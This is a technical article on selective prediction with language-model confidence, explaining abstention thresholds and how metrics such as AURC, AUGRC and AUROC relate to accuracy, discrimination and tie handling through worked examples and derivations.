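# Selective prediction with language-model confidence: when abstention gains and AUROC mislead

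## How selective prediction works and how it is scored

In selective prediction, a system gives a model's answer when some measure of confidence is high and withholds it when that measure is low. Older work calls this classification with a reject option, or selective classification. It suits settings where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, such as medical diagnosis, or a self-driving car that can hand control back to its driver. The usual setting for language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, is question answering, where the system either shows the model's answer or replies with something like "don't know".

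Selective prediction helps when wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than correct ones. Withholding low-confidence answers then removes a larger share of the errors than of the correct answers. Otherwise, the system discards answers more or less at random, and users get fewer answers without better accuracy. Several common evaluation metrics distinguish poorly between these two cases.

### The abstention rule

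The model first answers the question as it would if abstention were not an option. The system then compares a confidence signal, meaning any score or choice attached to that answer, with a threshold. If the signal is at or above the threshold, the system keeps the answer. Otherwise it abstains and either leaves the question unanswered or passes it on. In *The Art of Abstention*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021) considered passing withheld cases to a person or to a better model that costs more to run.

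*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses f(x) for the model's answer to question x, κ(x) for the confidence in that answer, and θ for the threshold. The system outputs f(x) if κ(x) ≥ θ and "don't know" otherwise. The model's answer does not depend on θ, so abstention can only withhold wrong answers without correcting them.

Four kinds of signal are in common use with language models:

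- A stated percentage. The model writes, next to its answer, how likely the answer is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reviews the work on this: Lin and colleagues showed that further training can make such statements useful, while Xiong and colleagues found that they are often too high.
- A token probability. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the system reads off the values for the tokens of the answer. In a variant that Kadavath and colleagues studied, P(True), the model receives a proposed answer and assesses whether it is correct; the probability of "true" is then the signal.
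- Agreement among samples. The system puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the output, and counts how often the same answer comes back.
- A keep-or-withdraw choice. After answering, the model either lets the answer stand or takes it back. This signal has only two values, so there is no dial to turn.

Two of these are similar to methods used with classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels. Softmax response is the largest probability in the model's output layer. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times with random parts switched off, and a large spread among the results indicates uncertainty.

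Whether softmax response or dropout works better has varied from study to study. When Geifman and El-Yaniv kept 60% of the answers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate was about 10% with softmax response and more than 20% with dropout. On two smaller image collections, the methods were nearly identical. Xin and colleagues found dropout consistently worse on language tasks, but Gu and Hopkins (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, found it significantly better on several of theirs. Part of this difference may come from the number of runs per answer, which was ten in Xin's main comparison and thirty in Gu and Hopkins's. A confidence signal that worked well elsewhere still needs testing on the model and questions at hand.

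Somebody also has to choose the threshold. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation who worked on machines for reading the printed characters on checks, derived a rule for this in 1957, in a paper that Ashok Agrawala later reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Let a misreading cost m, a rejection r and a correct reading c. The average cost is lowest if the machine rejects a character whenever the probability of its best candidate is below

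β = (m − r) / (m − c).

If the penalty is 10 for a misreading, 1 for a rejection and 0 for a correct reading, then β is 0.9, and the machine should reject anything it has less than a 90% chance of reading correctly. The rule is optimal when the probabilities are correct, and Chow assumed that the designer knew the statistics of the printing noise.

Few people who deploy a model know the true probabilities, and many can't quantify the costs either. Geifman and El-Yaniv gave the example of trying to quantify the cost of an autopilot disengaging. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2022) presents the cost model alongside an alternative that doesn't require known costs. The user either sets a maximum error rate for the kept answers and keeps as many as that allows, or sets the share of answers to keep and minimizes the error rate among them.

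### Scoring ten answers

Here are ten invented answers, sorted by confidence.

| Answer | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | yes |
| B | 95% | yes |
| C | 90% | yes |
| D | 85% | no |
| E | 80% | yes |
| F | 75% | yes |
| G | 70% | yes |
| H | 70% | no |
| I | 60% | yes |
| J | 40% | no |

The model is right on seven of the ten, so its accuracy on all questions is 70%.

At a threshold of 75%, the system keeps A to F, so its coverage, the share of questions on which it keeps the answer, is 60%. Five of those six answers are correct, which gives a selective accuracy of 83.3%. The selective-prediction gain, which is selective accuracy minus accuracy on all questions, is 13.3 percentage points. The system withholds two wrong answers (H and J) and two correct ones (G and I). At a threshold of 90%, it keeps only A, B and C. All three are correct, so the gain rises to 30 points, but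 the system now withholds four correct answers along with the three wrong ones.

Selective risk is one minus selective accuracy, and the risk-coverage curve plots it against coverage as the threshold moves. Three points on the curve for these answers are:

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Gain (points) | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 100% | 30 | 0% |
| 75% | 60% | 83.3% | 13.3 | 16.7% |
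| 40% | 100% | 70% | 0 | 30% |

A stricter threshold tends to lower the risk only when the signal is informative, though descriptions of selective prediction often assume that it always does. Even then, the risk can rise. In this example, raising the threshold from 75% to 85% increases the risk to 25%, because the system keeps A to D and one of the four is wrong.

The area under the curve (AURC) is the average selective risk as the threshold steps down through the answers, so lower is better. It is about 0.16 for the ten answers, compared with an average of 0.30 for an uninformative signal. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that AURC is also a weighted error count, with more weight on errors in higher-ranked answers. By their formula, with ten answers and no ties, an error in the top-ranked answer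 counts about 29 times as much as one in the bottom-ranked answer.

AUGRC, a newer variant that Traub and colleagues introduced in 2024, counts the kept errors as a share of all questions. At the 75% threshold that share is one in ten, while the selective risk is one in six. The first figure is how often the service gives a wrong answer, which someone who runs it may care about. A person who receives an answer wants the second, which is how likely that answer is to be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* draws the same distinction for methods with a statistical guarantee: a limit on the chance of releasing an incorrect answer is not a limit on the error rate among the released answers.

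Unlike the scores so far, AUROC measures the confidence signal alone. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of correct answers kept against the share of wrong answers kept as the threshold moves. It is easier to understand as the average score over all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, where a pair scores 1 if the correct answer has the higher confidence, ½ if the two are tied, and 0 otherwise. For example, seven correct and three wrong answers make 21 pairs.

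- J, at 40%, is below all seven correct answers: 7 points.
- H, at 70%, is below A, B, C, E and F, level with G and above I: 5½ points.
- D, at 85%, is below A, B and C only: 3 points.

The total is 15½ out of 21, which gives an AUROC of 0.74. Some authors call this the Type 2 AUROC to distinguish it from the older, more familiar AUROC, which measures how well a classifier's scores separate two classes of cases. Pugnana and Ruggieri use "AUC" in the older sense, but Xin and colleagues use it for the area under the risk-coverage curve, so it helps to check which one a paper reports.

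### Discrimination and calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If every value in the table were halved, it would still be 0.74. What it measures is discrimination, how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Calibration is a separate property: the agreement between the stated confidence and the share of answers that turn out correct. A model that is right on 70 questions out of 100 can have either one without the other:

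- Confidence of 70% on every answer: perfect calibration, AUROC 0.5.
- Confidence of 99% on every correct answer and 98% on every wrong one: poor calibration, AUROC 1.

The second signal is ideal for deciding what to keep. A threshold of 99% keeps all 70 correct answers and none of the errors, while any threshold on the first signal keeps everything or nothing. Geifman and El-Yaniv argued that selection needs only a coherent ranking, so softmax response can work even if, as critics object, its values are not real probabilities. Repairing calibration may therefore do nothing for selection. Xin and colleagues noted that temperature scaling, the most common repair, raises or lowers all confidence scores without changing their order. This is exactly true with two possible labels, but with more, some answers can swap places. Calibration still matters to anyone who reads the percentage as a probability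 or sets the threshold by Chow's formula.

The abstention rule works poorly when the AUROC is 0.5 or near 0. At 0.5, a correct answer is as likely to rank below a wrong one as above it, so the ranking carries no information and reversing it still gives 0.5. Near 0, wrong answers almost always have higher confidence than correct ones. This is called inversion, and an inverted signal is informative once the ranking is reversed. For example, inverting the ranking of the ten answers lowers the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.26, and keeping the low-confidence answers instead of the high-confidence ones brings it back to 0.74. Detecting inversion requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong. A user who applies the ordinary rule to a strongly inverted signal will do worse than one who picks answers at random.

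### From check readers to language models

Chow's 1957 paper also treated the version without costs, in which the designer fixes a rejection rate and minimizes the error rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived a general relation between the two rates. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named the risk-coverage trade-off and asked how much coverage a system can guarantee if it must never err. They found that with noise-free data and a finite set of candidate rules, the guaranteed coverage approaches 100% as the training data grow, but with an infinite set, in some cases the system has to reject everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv then applied the idea to deep neural networks. Their classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, was 93.5% accurate, and answering only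 79% of a test set cut its error rate to 0.9%. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested a model on a mix of familiar questions and kinds it had not trained on. The model's own probabilities were too high on the unfamiliar questions. Using these probabilities to decide when to answer gave 48% coverage at 80% selective accuracy, and training a second model to predict the errors raised coverage to 56%. The work on stated percentages and P(True) applied the same approach to language models.

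### High accuracy with an uninformative signal

The CIFAR-10 result is convincing because accuracy is given for all questions as well as for the kept ones. Accuracy on the kept questions alone is weak evidence about the confidence signal, and some summary scores have the same weakness. Gu and Hopkins built a small example with two models, one right on six answers out of ten and the other on nine. They scored a confidence signal for each by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots accuracy on the kept answers against the share of correct answers kept. Both signals scored about 0.86. Random confidence averages about 0.64 with the first model and 0.91 with the second, so the first signal was better than chance and the second was worse. Comparing each right answer with each wrong one shows the same difference, since the first signal gives the right answer more confidence in 17 of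 24 pairs and the second does so in only 2 of 9.

A system can have high selective accuracy even when its confidence contributes nothing to it. If a model answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly and each answer gets a random confidence score, keeping the half with the highest scores gives a selective accuracy of 95% on average, so the average gain is zero. Another model might answer only 60 questions correctly but have a confidence signal that raises its accuracy to 90% at the same coverage. Its selective accuracy is lower, even though its confidence helps identify correct answers and the first model's does not.

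## What follows from the formulas: accuracy, discrimination and gain

The gain from withholding low-confidence answers depends on both the confidence signal and how accurate the model already is. For a keep-or-withdraw signal, a short formula separates these two effects.

### The gain from a two-valued signal

Let A be the model's accuracy on all questions, p the share of its correct answers that the system keeps, and q the share of its wrong answers that the system keeps. The difference p − q is Youden's J. It is 1 if the system keeps every correct answer and no wrong ones, 0 if it keeps the same share of each, and negative if it keeps a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones.

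Coverage k is the correct answers kept plus the wrong answers kept, both as shares of all questions:

k = Ap + (1 − A)q

Selective accuracy is Ap / k, so the gain is Ap / k − A, or A(p − k) / k. Putting the expression for k into the bracket gives p − k = (1 − A)(p − q), and therefore

gain = A(1 − A)J / k.

The gain has the same sign as J, but its size also depends on A(1 − A). This factor is 0.24 at 60% accuracy, 0.074 at 92% and 0.01 at 99%. An accurate model makes few errors, so even a good signal can remove only a few.

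Selective accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the gain can't exceed 1 − A, which is 8 percentage points for a model that is right 92% of the time. The limit is lower if coverage k is above A, because the model must then keep some wrong answers even with a perfect confidence signal. The largest possible gain is then A(1 − k) / k, or 2.8 points for a 92%-accurate model that keeps 97% of its answers.

J also determines the AUROC of a two-valued signal. AUROC is the average score from comparing a random correct answer with a random wrong one. A pair scores one point if the system keeps the correct answer and withholds the wrong one, which has probability p(1 − q). It scores half a point if the system keeps both or withholds both, which has probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The average score is therefore (1 + J) / 2. This does not depend on accuracy, so two models with very different accuracy can have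 the same AUROC.

### Four cases

The table applies these formulas to four invented signals.

| Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | AUROC | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 97% | 97% | 0.5 | 97% | 92% | 0 |
| 92% | 90% | 75% | 0.575 | 88.8% | 93.2% | 1.2 |
| 92% | 85% | 95% | 0.45 | 85.8% | 91.1% | −0.9 |
| 60% | 90% | 75% | 0.575 | 84% | 64.3% | 4.3 |

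The first row shows blanket confidence, which is high confidence on nearly every answer, right or wrong. The system withholds 3% of the answers without any benefit.

The signal in the third row is inverted. Out of 1,000 questions, the system withholds 138 correct answers and only 4 wrong ones, while withholding the same number at random would catch about 11 wrong ones. Selective accuracy is still 91.1% because only 80 of the 1,000 answers were wrong to begin with. Even if the system kept all 80, selective accuracy at this coverage would be 90.7%, so any confidence signal would give a figure above 90% here.

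The second and fourth rows use the same signal on two models. Per 1,000 questions, the system withholds 92 correct answers to remove 20 wrong ones with the 92%-accurate model, and 60 correct answers to remove 100 wrong ones with the 60%-accurate model. It therefore loses 4.6 correct answers per error removed with the first model and 0.6 with the second. Whether abstaining is worthwhile in either case depends on how harmful errors and abstentions are.

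A small gain in percentage points can still be a sizeable share of the error rate. The signal cuts the more accurate model's error rate from 8% to 6.8%, a reduction of about 16%, and the less accurate model's from 40% to 35.7%, a reduction of about 11%. Someone who cares about how many errors remain may want to divide the gain by the error rate, 1 − A, before comparing models.

Gain also depends on coverage, which is in the denominator. With a 92%-accurate model, a signal that keeps all the correct answers and 85% of the wrong ones gives a gain of 1.1 points at 98.8% coverage. A signal that keeps only 15% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones gives a gain of 8 points, the most possible, at 13.8% coverage. Both signals have a J of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.575. So a gain means little without the coverage, and an AUROC fairly close to 0.5 doesn't rule out a small group of answers that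 users can rely on.

### From one threshold to all of them

A threshold turns a signal with many values into a two-valued one, so the gain formula holds at every threshold, each with its own J and k. J is the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal at that threshold.

The formula also leads to AUGRC, which measures kept errors as a share of all questions, averaged over all coverage levels. At coverage k, this share would be (1 − A)k with random confidence and is (1 − A)q with the actual signal. The difference is A(1 − A)J, which is the gain multiplied by coverage.

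What remains is to average J over all coverage levels. As the threshold falls, the system adds answers one at a time. Averaged over the steps that add a wrong answer, J is the area between the ROC curve and the diagonal, which is AUROC − 0.5. Averaged over the steps that add a correct answer, it is the same area measured sideways. The overall average is thus AUROC − 0.5 whatever the mix of right and wrong answers, and the improvement in AUGRC over random ranking is

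A(1 − A)(AUROC − 0.5).

Random ranking itself has an AUGRC of (1 − A) / 2. Subtracting the improvement gives the identity that Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, derived by a different route:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · A(1 − A) + (1 − A)² / 2

With a perfect ranking, which accepts every correct answer before any wrong one, only the last term remains. For the ten answers in the earlier example, with an accuracy of 70% and an AUROC of 0.74, the two terms are 0.055 and 0.045. The AUGRC is therefore 0.10, compared with 0.15 for random confidence. These values assume linear interpolation between coverage levels. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) points out that a cruder way of summing adds a little for every error, which can change which system scores better.

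AUGRC is also half the probability that the more confident of two randomly drawn answers is wrong. Traub and colleagues describe it as the full probability, which is off by a factor of two. For example, when confidence is random, the more confident answer is wrong with probability 1 − A, but their own formula gives an AUGRC of (1 − A)/2.

### When accuracy outweighs the ranking

AUGRC depends on both accuracy and ranking, so a high value of one can make up for a low value of the other. For example, a 95%-accurate model whose confidence is random gets a better (lower) AUGRC than a 75%-accurate model whose confidence ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

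| Measure | 95% accurate, random confidence | 75% accurate, perfect ranking | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | higher |
| AUGRC | 0.025 | 0.031 | lower |
| AURC | 0.050 | 0.034 | lower |

The first model has the better AUGRC even though its confidence does not help distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. It has the worse AURC, so the two measures of the whole system rank the models differently.

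Both results are correct. If the system answers 70% of the questions, the second model makes no errors, while 5% of the first model's answers are wrong. If it has to answer every question, the second model's error rate is 25% and the first's is still 5%. The second model is better up to a coverage of about 79%, and the first is better beyond that. AUGRC divides errors by the number of questions asked, so the many errors near full coverage weigh heavily. AURC divides by the number of answers kept, which gives more weight to the low-coverage range.

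For models that are already accurate, small changes in accuracy can offset large changes in ranking. If the 95%-accurate model has random confidence, raising its accuracy by one percentage point lowers the AUGRC from 0.025 to 0.020. To get the same improvement from the confidence signal, its AUROC would have to rise from 0.5 to about 0.605. A new model version can therefore have a better AUGRC than the old one even though its confidence has become less informative. Traub and colleagues would regard this as correct behaviour, since they want a measure that improves whenever accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays fixed. They proved that their formula has this property by showing that both partial derivatives are negative.

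### Models with equal accuracy

Much of the disagreement between measures disappears if the models have the same accuracy. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2020) states that, for two models of equal accuracy, one model's ROC curve dominates the other's (is at least as good everywhere) if and only if its risk-coverage curve does too.

This is because, at a fixed coverage, both systems keep the same number of answers, so the one that keeps more correct answers must keep fewer wrong ones. That system has a lower selective risk. It also has a higher p and a lower q, which is a better position on the ROC plot. If this holds at every coverage level, it holds along the whole of both curves.

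The theorem covers only curves that don't cross. If they cross, AUROC and AURC can still rank two equally accurate models in opposite orders. AUROC and AUGRC always rank such models the same way, because at a fixed accuracy the identity makes one a linear function of the other. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, compared two confidence signals from the same predictor, and therefore with the same accuracy. It concluded that AUGRC could not serve as an independent check on AUROC, and confirmed the identity on its own runs to within 0.00001. An average over the curve can also hide a difference at the threshold someone plans to use. In one of that study's tests, the signal with the better overall curve was 8.2 percentage points behind at the 10% operating point, though the data did not establish which signal was better.

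### Models with unequal accuracy

Ding and colleagues argued that AUROC shouldn't be used to choose between models that differ in accuracy. They tested a CIFAR-10 neural network on 10,000 images, then made worse versions of it by counting its least confident correct answers as wrong. Nothing else changed, so each version was at least as bad as the previous one at every threshold.

| Answers changed to wrong | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC (× 100) |
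|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.937 | 0.438 |
| 20 | 95.1% | 0.942 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.3% | 0.958 | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.3% | 0.981 | 0.605 |

AUROC improved as the model got worse because the extra errors all had low confidence. These errors were easy to separate from the remaining correct answers, which raised the average over all pairs. AURC got worse, as it should have. Ding and colleagues warned that judging methods by AUROC implicitly rewards researchers for making a model less accurate.

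This is a strong argument against using AUROC to pick a system, but a weaker one against using it to measure the signal, because the signal in the last row does separate that model's right and wrong answers better. The table, read from bottom to top, also shows that if a model improves by fixing the errors it was least confident about, its AUROC falls, even though the system is now at least as good at every threshold. A lower AUROC in a newer, more accurate model is therefore not by itself evidence of a problem with its confidence.

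Ding and colleagues also claimed that readers cannot tell which system is better from accuracy and AUROC together. This is true if "better" means a lower AURC, which depends on exactly where the errors fall in the ranking, but not if it means a lower AUGRC, which can be calculated from accuracy and AUROC. A paper that reports those two numbers therefore adds no information by also reporting AUGRC, which only combines them in a particular way.

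### High-confidence errors in AURC

Traub and colleagues objected instead that AURC gives too much weight to a few errors at the top of the ranking. Zhou and colleagues showed that, in the limit of many answers, an error has a weight of −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of answers with equal or lower confidence. The average weight is 1. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6, and there is no upper limit. With AUGRC the weight is proportional to G, so when scaled to the same average, it is 1 in the middle and never more than 2.

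Traub and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a toy example of three rankings of 20 answers. The arrangements below are new but follow the same pattern.

| Position of the wrong answers | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 20th | 90% | 0.50 | 0.182 | 0.050 |
| 10th and 11th | 90% | 0.50 | 0.072 | 0.050 |
| 8th to 11th | 80% | 0.44 | 0.166 | 0.110 |

The first two rankings have the same accuracy and AUROC, but the first has more than twice the AURC of the second. The third has lower accuracy and AUROC than the first, yet its AURC is lower, and therefore better. Nearly all of the first ranking's AURC comes from the single error at the top of the ranking.

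Traub and colleagues consider this a flaw, but a user who wants only the most confident answers might disagree. If the system keeps two answers out of 20, one is wrong under the first ranking and neither is wrong under the third. The third ranking has lower risk below 40% coverage and higher risk above it. So the AURC result is reasonable for a system that will answer few questions but misleading for one that will answer most of them.

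The same thing happened with two real classifiers on CIFAR-10. One used a score that the network learned during training, by a method called Deep Gamblers, and the other used the spread of results under Monte Carlo dropout. The Deep Gamblers classifier had higher accuracy (95.0% compared with 94.6%) and a slightly higher AUROC (0.9340 compared with 0.9338). Its AUGRC was also better (0.00434 compared with 0.00482), but its AURC was worse (0.00553 compared with 0.00535). Traub and colleagues traced the AURC result to a few high-confidence errors. Only four of the classifier's 446 errors fell in the most confident 27% of its answers, but these four produced visible peaks in the risk curve.

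The two AUROC values are practically identical, so the example mainly shows the effect of a 0.4-point difference in accuracy. It also shows how fragile AURC can be. Most of the high-confidence errors were on ambiguous or mislabeled pictures, so a few bad labels may have decided the comparison.

To find out how often the choice of measure matters, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image collections, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. The top three changed on five of the six. On CIFAR-10, the Deep Gamblers score moved from eighth place to third. Rankings under both measures were stable across 500 resamples of each test set, so the differences are unlikely to be due to which test images happened to be chosen. This is good evidence that the measures disagree in practice, at least for image classifiers. Which measure is right is a separate question that depends on whether errors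 should count per question asked or per answer given.

Both measures also treat all errors as equally serious. *UtilityBench* (2026) proved that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage level, and hence the same AURC, even when one system's errors are more serious than the other's.

### Attempts to remove the effect of accuracy

Researchers have tried to judge the confidence signal alone by subtracting or dividing out the contribution of accuracy. The most common attempt is excess AURC, the model's AURC minus the AURC it would have with an ideal signal, which ranks all correct answers ahead of all wrong ones. An ideal signal therefore scores zero at any accuracy.

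The excess AURC of an uninformative confidence signal depends on the model's accuracy, A. With many answers, random confidence has an AURC of 1 − A and ideal confidence has an AURC of (1 − A) + A ln A, so the excess AURC of random confidence is −A ln A. This is 0.216 for a model with 75% accuracy and 0.049 for one with 95%. Since lower is better, uninformative confidence looks over four times better with the more accurate model.

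Ding and colleagues rejected excess AURC because it ignores differences in accuracy, while Traub and colleagues rejected it because it is still sensitive to them. Both objections have some basis, even though they seem contradictory. Subtracting the ideal AURC removes the credit a model should get for making fewer errors, but the result still depends on the number of errors.

The same subtraction works better with AUGRC. Removing the ideal value of (1 − A)² / 2 leaves (1 − AUROC) · A(1 − A). Dividing this by A(1 − A) gives 1 − AUROC, so isolating the signal this way recovers AUROC.

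Gu and Hopkins arrived at almost the same measure in a different way. Xin and colleagues had proposed counting the pairs in which a wrong answer has higher confidence than a correct one, and dividing by the square of the number of answers. Each of the two ten-answer examples from Gu and Hopkins described earlier has seven such pairs, so the better-than-random signal and the worse-than-random one both score 7/100. Gu and Hopkins instead divided by the number of pairs that contain one correct and one wrong answer, then subtracted the result from one to get a measure they called refinement. It is 0 for the worst ranking and 1 for the best, and random confidence averages 0.5 at any accuracy. The two examples score 0.71 and 0.22.

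If no two answers have the same confidence, refinement equals AUROC. Gu and Hopkins criticized the usual curve-based measures as a group for mixing in accuracy, but that criticism does not apply to AUROC.

Refinement handles ties badly. Its formula penalizes only pairs in which the wrong answer has strictly higher confidence, so tied pairs count as correctly ranked. A model that reports the same confidence on every answer therefore gets a perfect score of 1. For a two-valued signal, refinement equals 1 − q(1 − p), which gives 0.97 for the blanket-confidence signal in the table of four cases and 0.86 for the inverted one. AUROC gives 0.5 and 0.45 for the same signals. This makes refinement as Gu and Hopkins defined it unsuitable for keep-or-withdraw choices, and risky for stated percentages if a model uses only a few values.

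### Which measure answers which question

Papers on language models now use most of these measures. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls AURC a popular summary, and *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports excess AURC beside AUROC. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports accuracy, AUROC, AUGRC and an accuracy version of AURC. Reporting several is sensible, because they answer different questions:

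- Does this model's confidence separate its right answers from its wrong ones? AUROC answers this, and so does refinement if there are no ties.
- Which complete system has the lower error rate among the answers it gives, averaged over all coverage levels? This is AURC.
- Which complete system gives fewer wrong answers per question asked, averaged in the same way? This is AUGRC.
- How much does abstaining help at the threshold in use? This is the selective-prediction gain, together with the coverage and the accuracy on all questions.

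AUROC is the natural choice for testing whether confidence carries any information, because an uninformative signal scores 0.5 at any accuracy. AURC and AUGRC make more sense for choosing between finished systems, particularly if a method changes the model's answers as well as its confidence. Gu and Hopkins made the same distinction in their experiments. One method they tested alters how the model is trained, which can change its accuracy. They tuned that method using the area under the precision-recall curve because it combines the quality of the answers with the quality of the confidence signal.

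The algebra does not predict p and q for a particular model. The table of four cases gave the 60%-accurate and 92%-accurate models the same signal, but real models need not behave that way. A more accurate model may make fewer low-confidence errors, leaving mostly high-confidence ones. Then J would fall as accuracy rose, and the gain would shrink faster than A(1 − A) alone implies. Alternatively, the confidence of a more accurate model may identify its remaining errors more reliably, which would offset some of the lost gain. Only measurements on real answers can distinguish between these possibilities, and at 92% accuracy a test of 100 questions contains just eight wrong answers for estimating q.

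## When many answers share one confidence value

The measures described so far depend on ranking answers by confidence, but language models often give many answers the same confidence value, which leaves those answers unranked relative to one another. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and to state its confidence as a percentage. Across 872 test sentences, the model used only eight different percentages, and it stated exactly 95% for more than half of its answers.

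When many answers share one confidence value, an instruction such as "keep the 70% of answers with the highest confidence" doesn't specify a unique set of answers. If 95% of the answers share one score, choosing which of them to keep requires a criterion other than confidence, and that choice can change the result more than the confidence signal does.

### Three ways to keep 70% of the answers

Suppose a model answers 920 of 1,000 questions correctly. It gives 950 answers a confidence of 95%, and 880 of those are correct. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 80%, and 40 of those are correct. Accuracy is 92.6% in the first group and 80% in the second, so the confidence values carry a little information. The gain at 70% coverage depends on how the evaluator treats ties.

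| Treatment of ties | Answers kept | Selective accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only thresholds that exist | 950 | 92.6% | 0.6 |
| Average over all ways of breaking the tie | 700 | 92.6% | 0.6 |
| Take tied answers in file order | 700 | 90% to 100% | −2 to 8 |

No threshold gives 70% coverage, because a threshold of 95% keeps all 950 answers and anything stricter keeps none. Averaging over ties amounts to drawing 700 of the 950 at random, so the expected accuracy is that of the whole group. If file order breaks the ties, the result depends on where the group's 70 wrong answers are in the file. Accuracy falls to 90% if they come first, because the system keeps all of them, and rises to 100% if they come last, which is the largest gain possible for a 92%-accurate model.

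File order is often far from random, because many datasets group their questions by subject or class. Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026) faced this problem in *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, where the model classified images of bowel tissue and its stated confidence took only four values. They broke the ties at random 200 times and averaged the results, so that the order of the images in the file could not affect the score.

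The average over random draws has a simple formula, so repeated draws are not strictly necessary. Suppose the system can keep m answers from a tied group, a share b of that group is correct, and c correct answers rank above it. The expected number of correct answers kept is c + mb, and dividing by the total number of answers kept gives the expected selective accuracy. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses this kind of average at every step of its AURC calculation. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* notes that the usual AURC formula, which ranks answers one at a time, assumes there are no ties.

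Tie order matters in real evaluations too. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, tested a small language model on 50 school mathematics problems and kept the 30 answers with the most agreement among four samples. The cutoff fell inside a group of eight tied answers. When ties followed the stored order, all 30 kept answers were correct. Averaged over ways of breaking the tie, accuracy was 99.2%, ranging from 96.7% to 100%. The difference is small, but reporting "100% accuracy at 60% coverage" makes the result sound much stronger than the data support.

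Using only existing thresholds can also distort a comparison of two methods at equal coverage. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, compared a trained filter with a simpler rule for accepting answers to mathematics problems. The filter's scores had many ties and the code accepted each tied group whole, so in one test the filter kept 87.3% of the answers when it should have matched the simpler rule's 59.3%. In this comparison, none of the differences between the methods was distinguishable from zero. Cochran then rescored the stored answers at equal coverage, breaking ties at random and averaging over 100 draws. The filter's false-positive rate was then lower than the simpler rule's by 1.4 and 15.5 percentage points in the two main tests, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Cochran chose this tie rule only after finding the error, which weakens the evidence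 somewhat, although the rule uses no information about which answers are correct.

An evaluator who divides stated percentages into "high" and "low" at each model's median must make a similar choice about values equal to the median. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, tested both options in a procedure that classifies confidence signals as valid or invalid. It classified 31 of 33 models as valid when these values counted as high, but 28 of the 33 as invalid when they counted as low. Cacioli replaced the median with fixed cut points and now averages selective accuracy over ties. An earlier paper, *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), reported gains at fixed coverage from a four-level score without stating a tie rule. This omission is a further problem with its DeepSeek-R1 figures, which have since been withdrawn because of a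 scoring error.

Using only the confidence values that occur in the data as thresholds evaluates a system that applies one cutoff to every answer. The gain should then be reported with the coverage that the cutoff actually produces. Averaging over ties instead evaluates a system that chooses at random among equally confident answers. Ties should not be broken by file order, because no one would want to run a system that selects answers that way.

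### Ties in AUROC

When a confidence signal takes only a few values, many pairs of correct and wrong answers are tied. AUROC should give each tie half credit, so constant confidence, which can't separate correct from wrong answers, scores 0.5. If the code gives ties no credit, the same signal scores 0 and looks perfectly inverted. If it gives them full credit, the signal scores 1 and looks perfectly informative.

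Most signals are not exactly constant, but the error can still be large. For a two-valued signal that keeps a share p of correct answers and a share q of wrong ones, AUROC is p(1 − q) if only strict wins count and 1 − q(1 − p) if ties also count as wins. The second value is the same as Gu and Hopkins's refinement. The standard AUROC is the midpoint of the two, (1 + J) / 2, where J = p − q.

| Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Strict wins only | Ties count half | Ties count as wins |
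|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 97% | 97% | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 75% | 0.23 | 0.575 | 0.93 |
| 85% | 95% | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.86 |

Strict counting makes the weak but useful signal in the third row look badly inverted, while counting ties as wins makes the inverted signal in the last row look good.

Reversing the signal is a quick way to check whether a low AUROC comes from an inverted signal or from ties. If ties count half, the AUROCs of a signal and its reverse add up to 1, so an inverted signal that scores 0.03 scores 0.97 after reversal. With strict counting, the blanket-confidence signal in the second row scores 0.03 in both directions, so its low score comes from ties.

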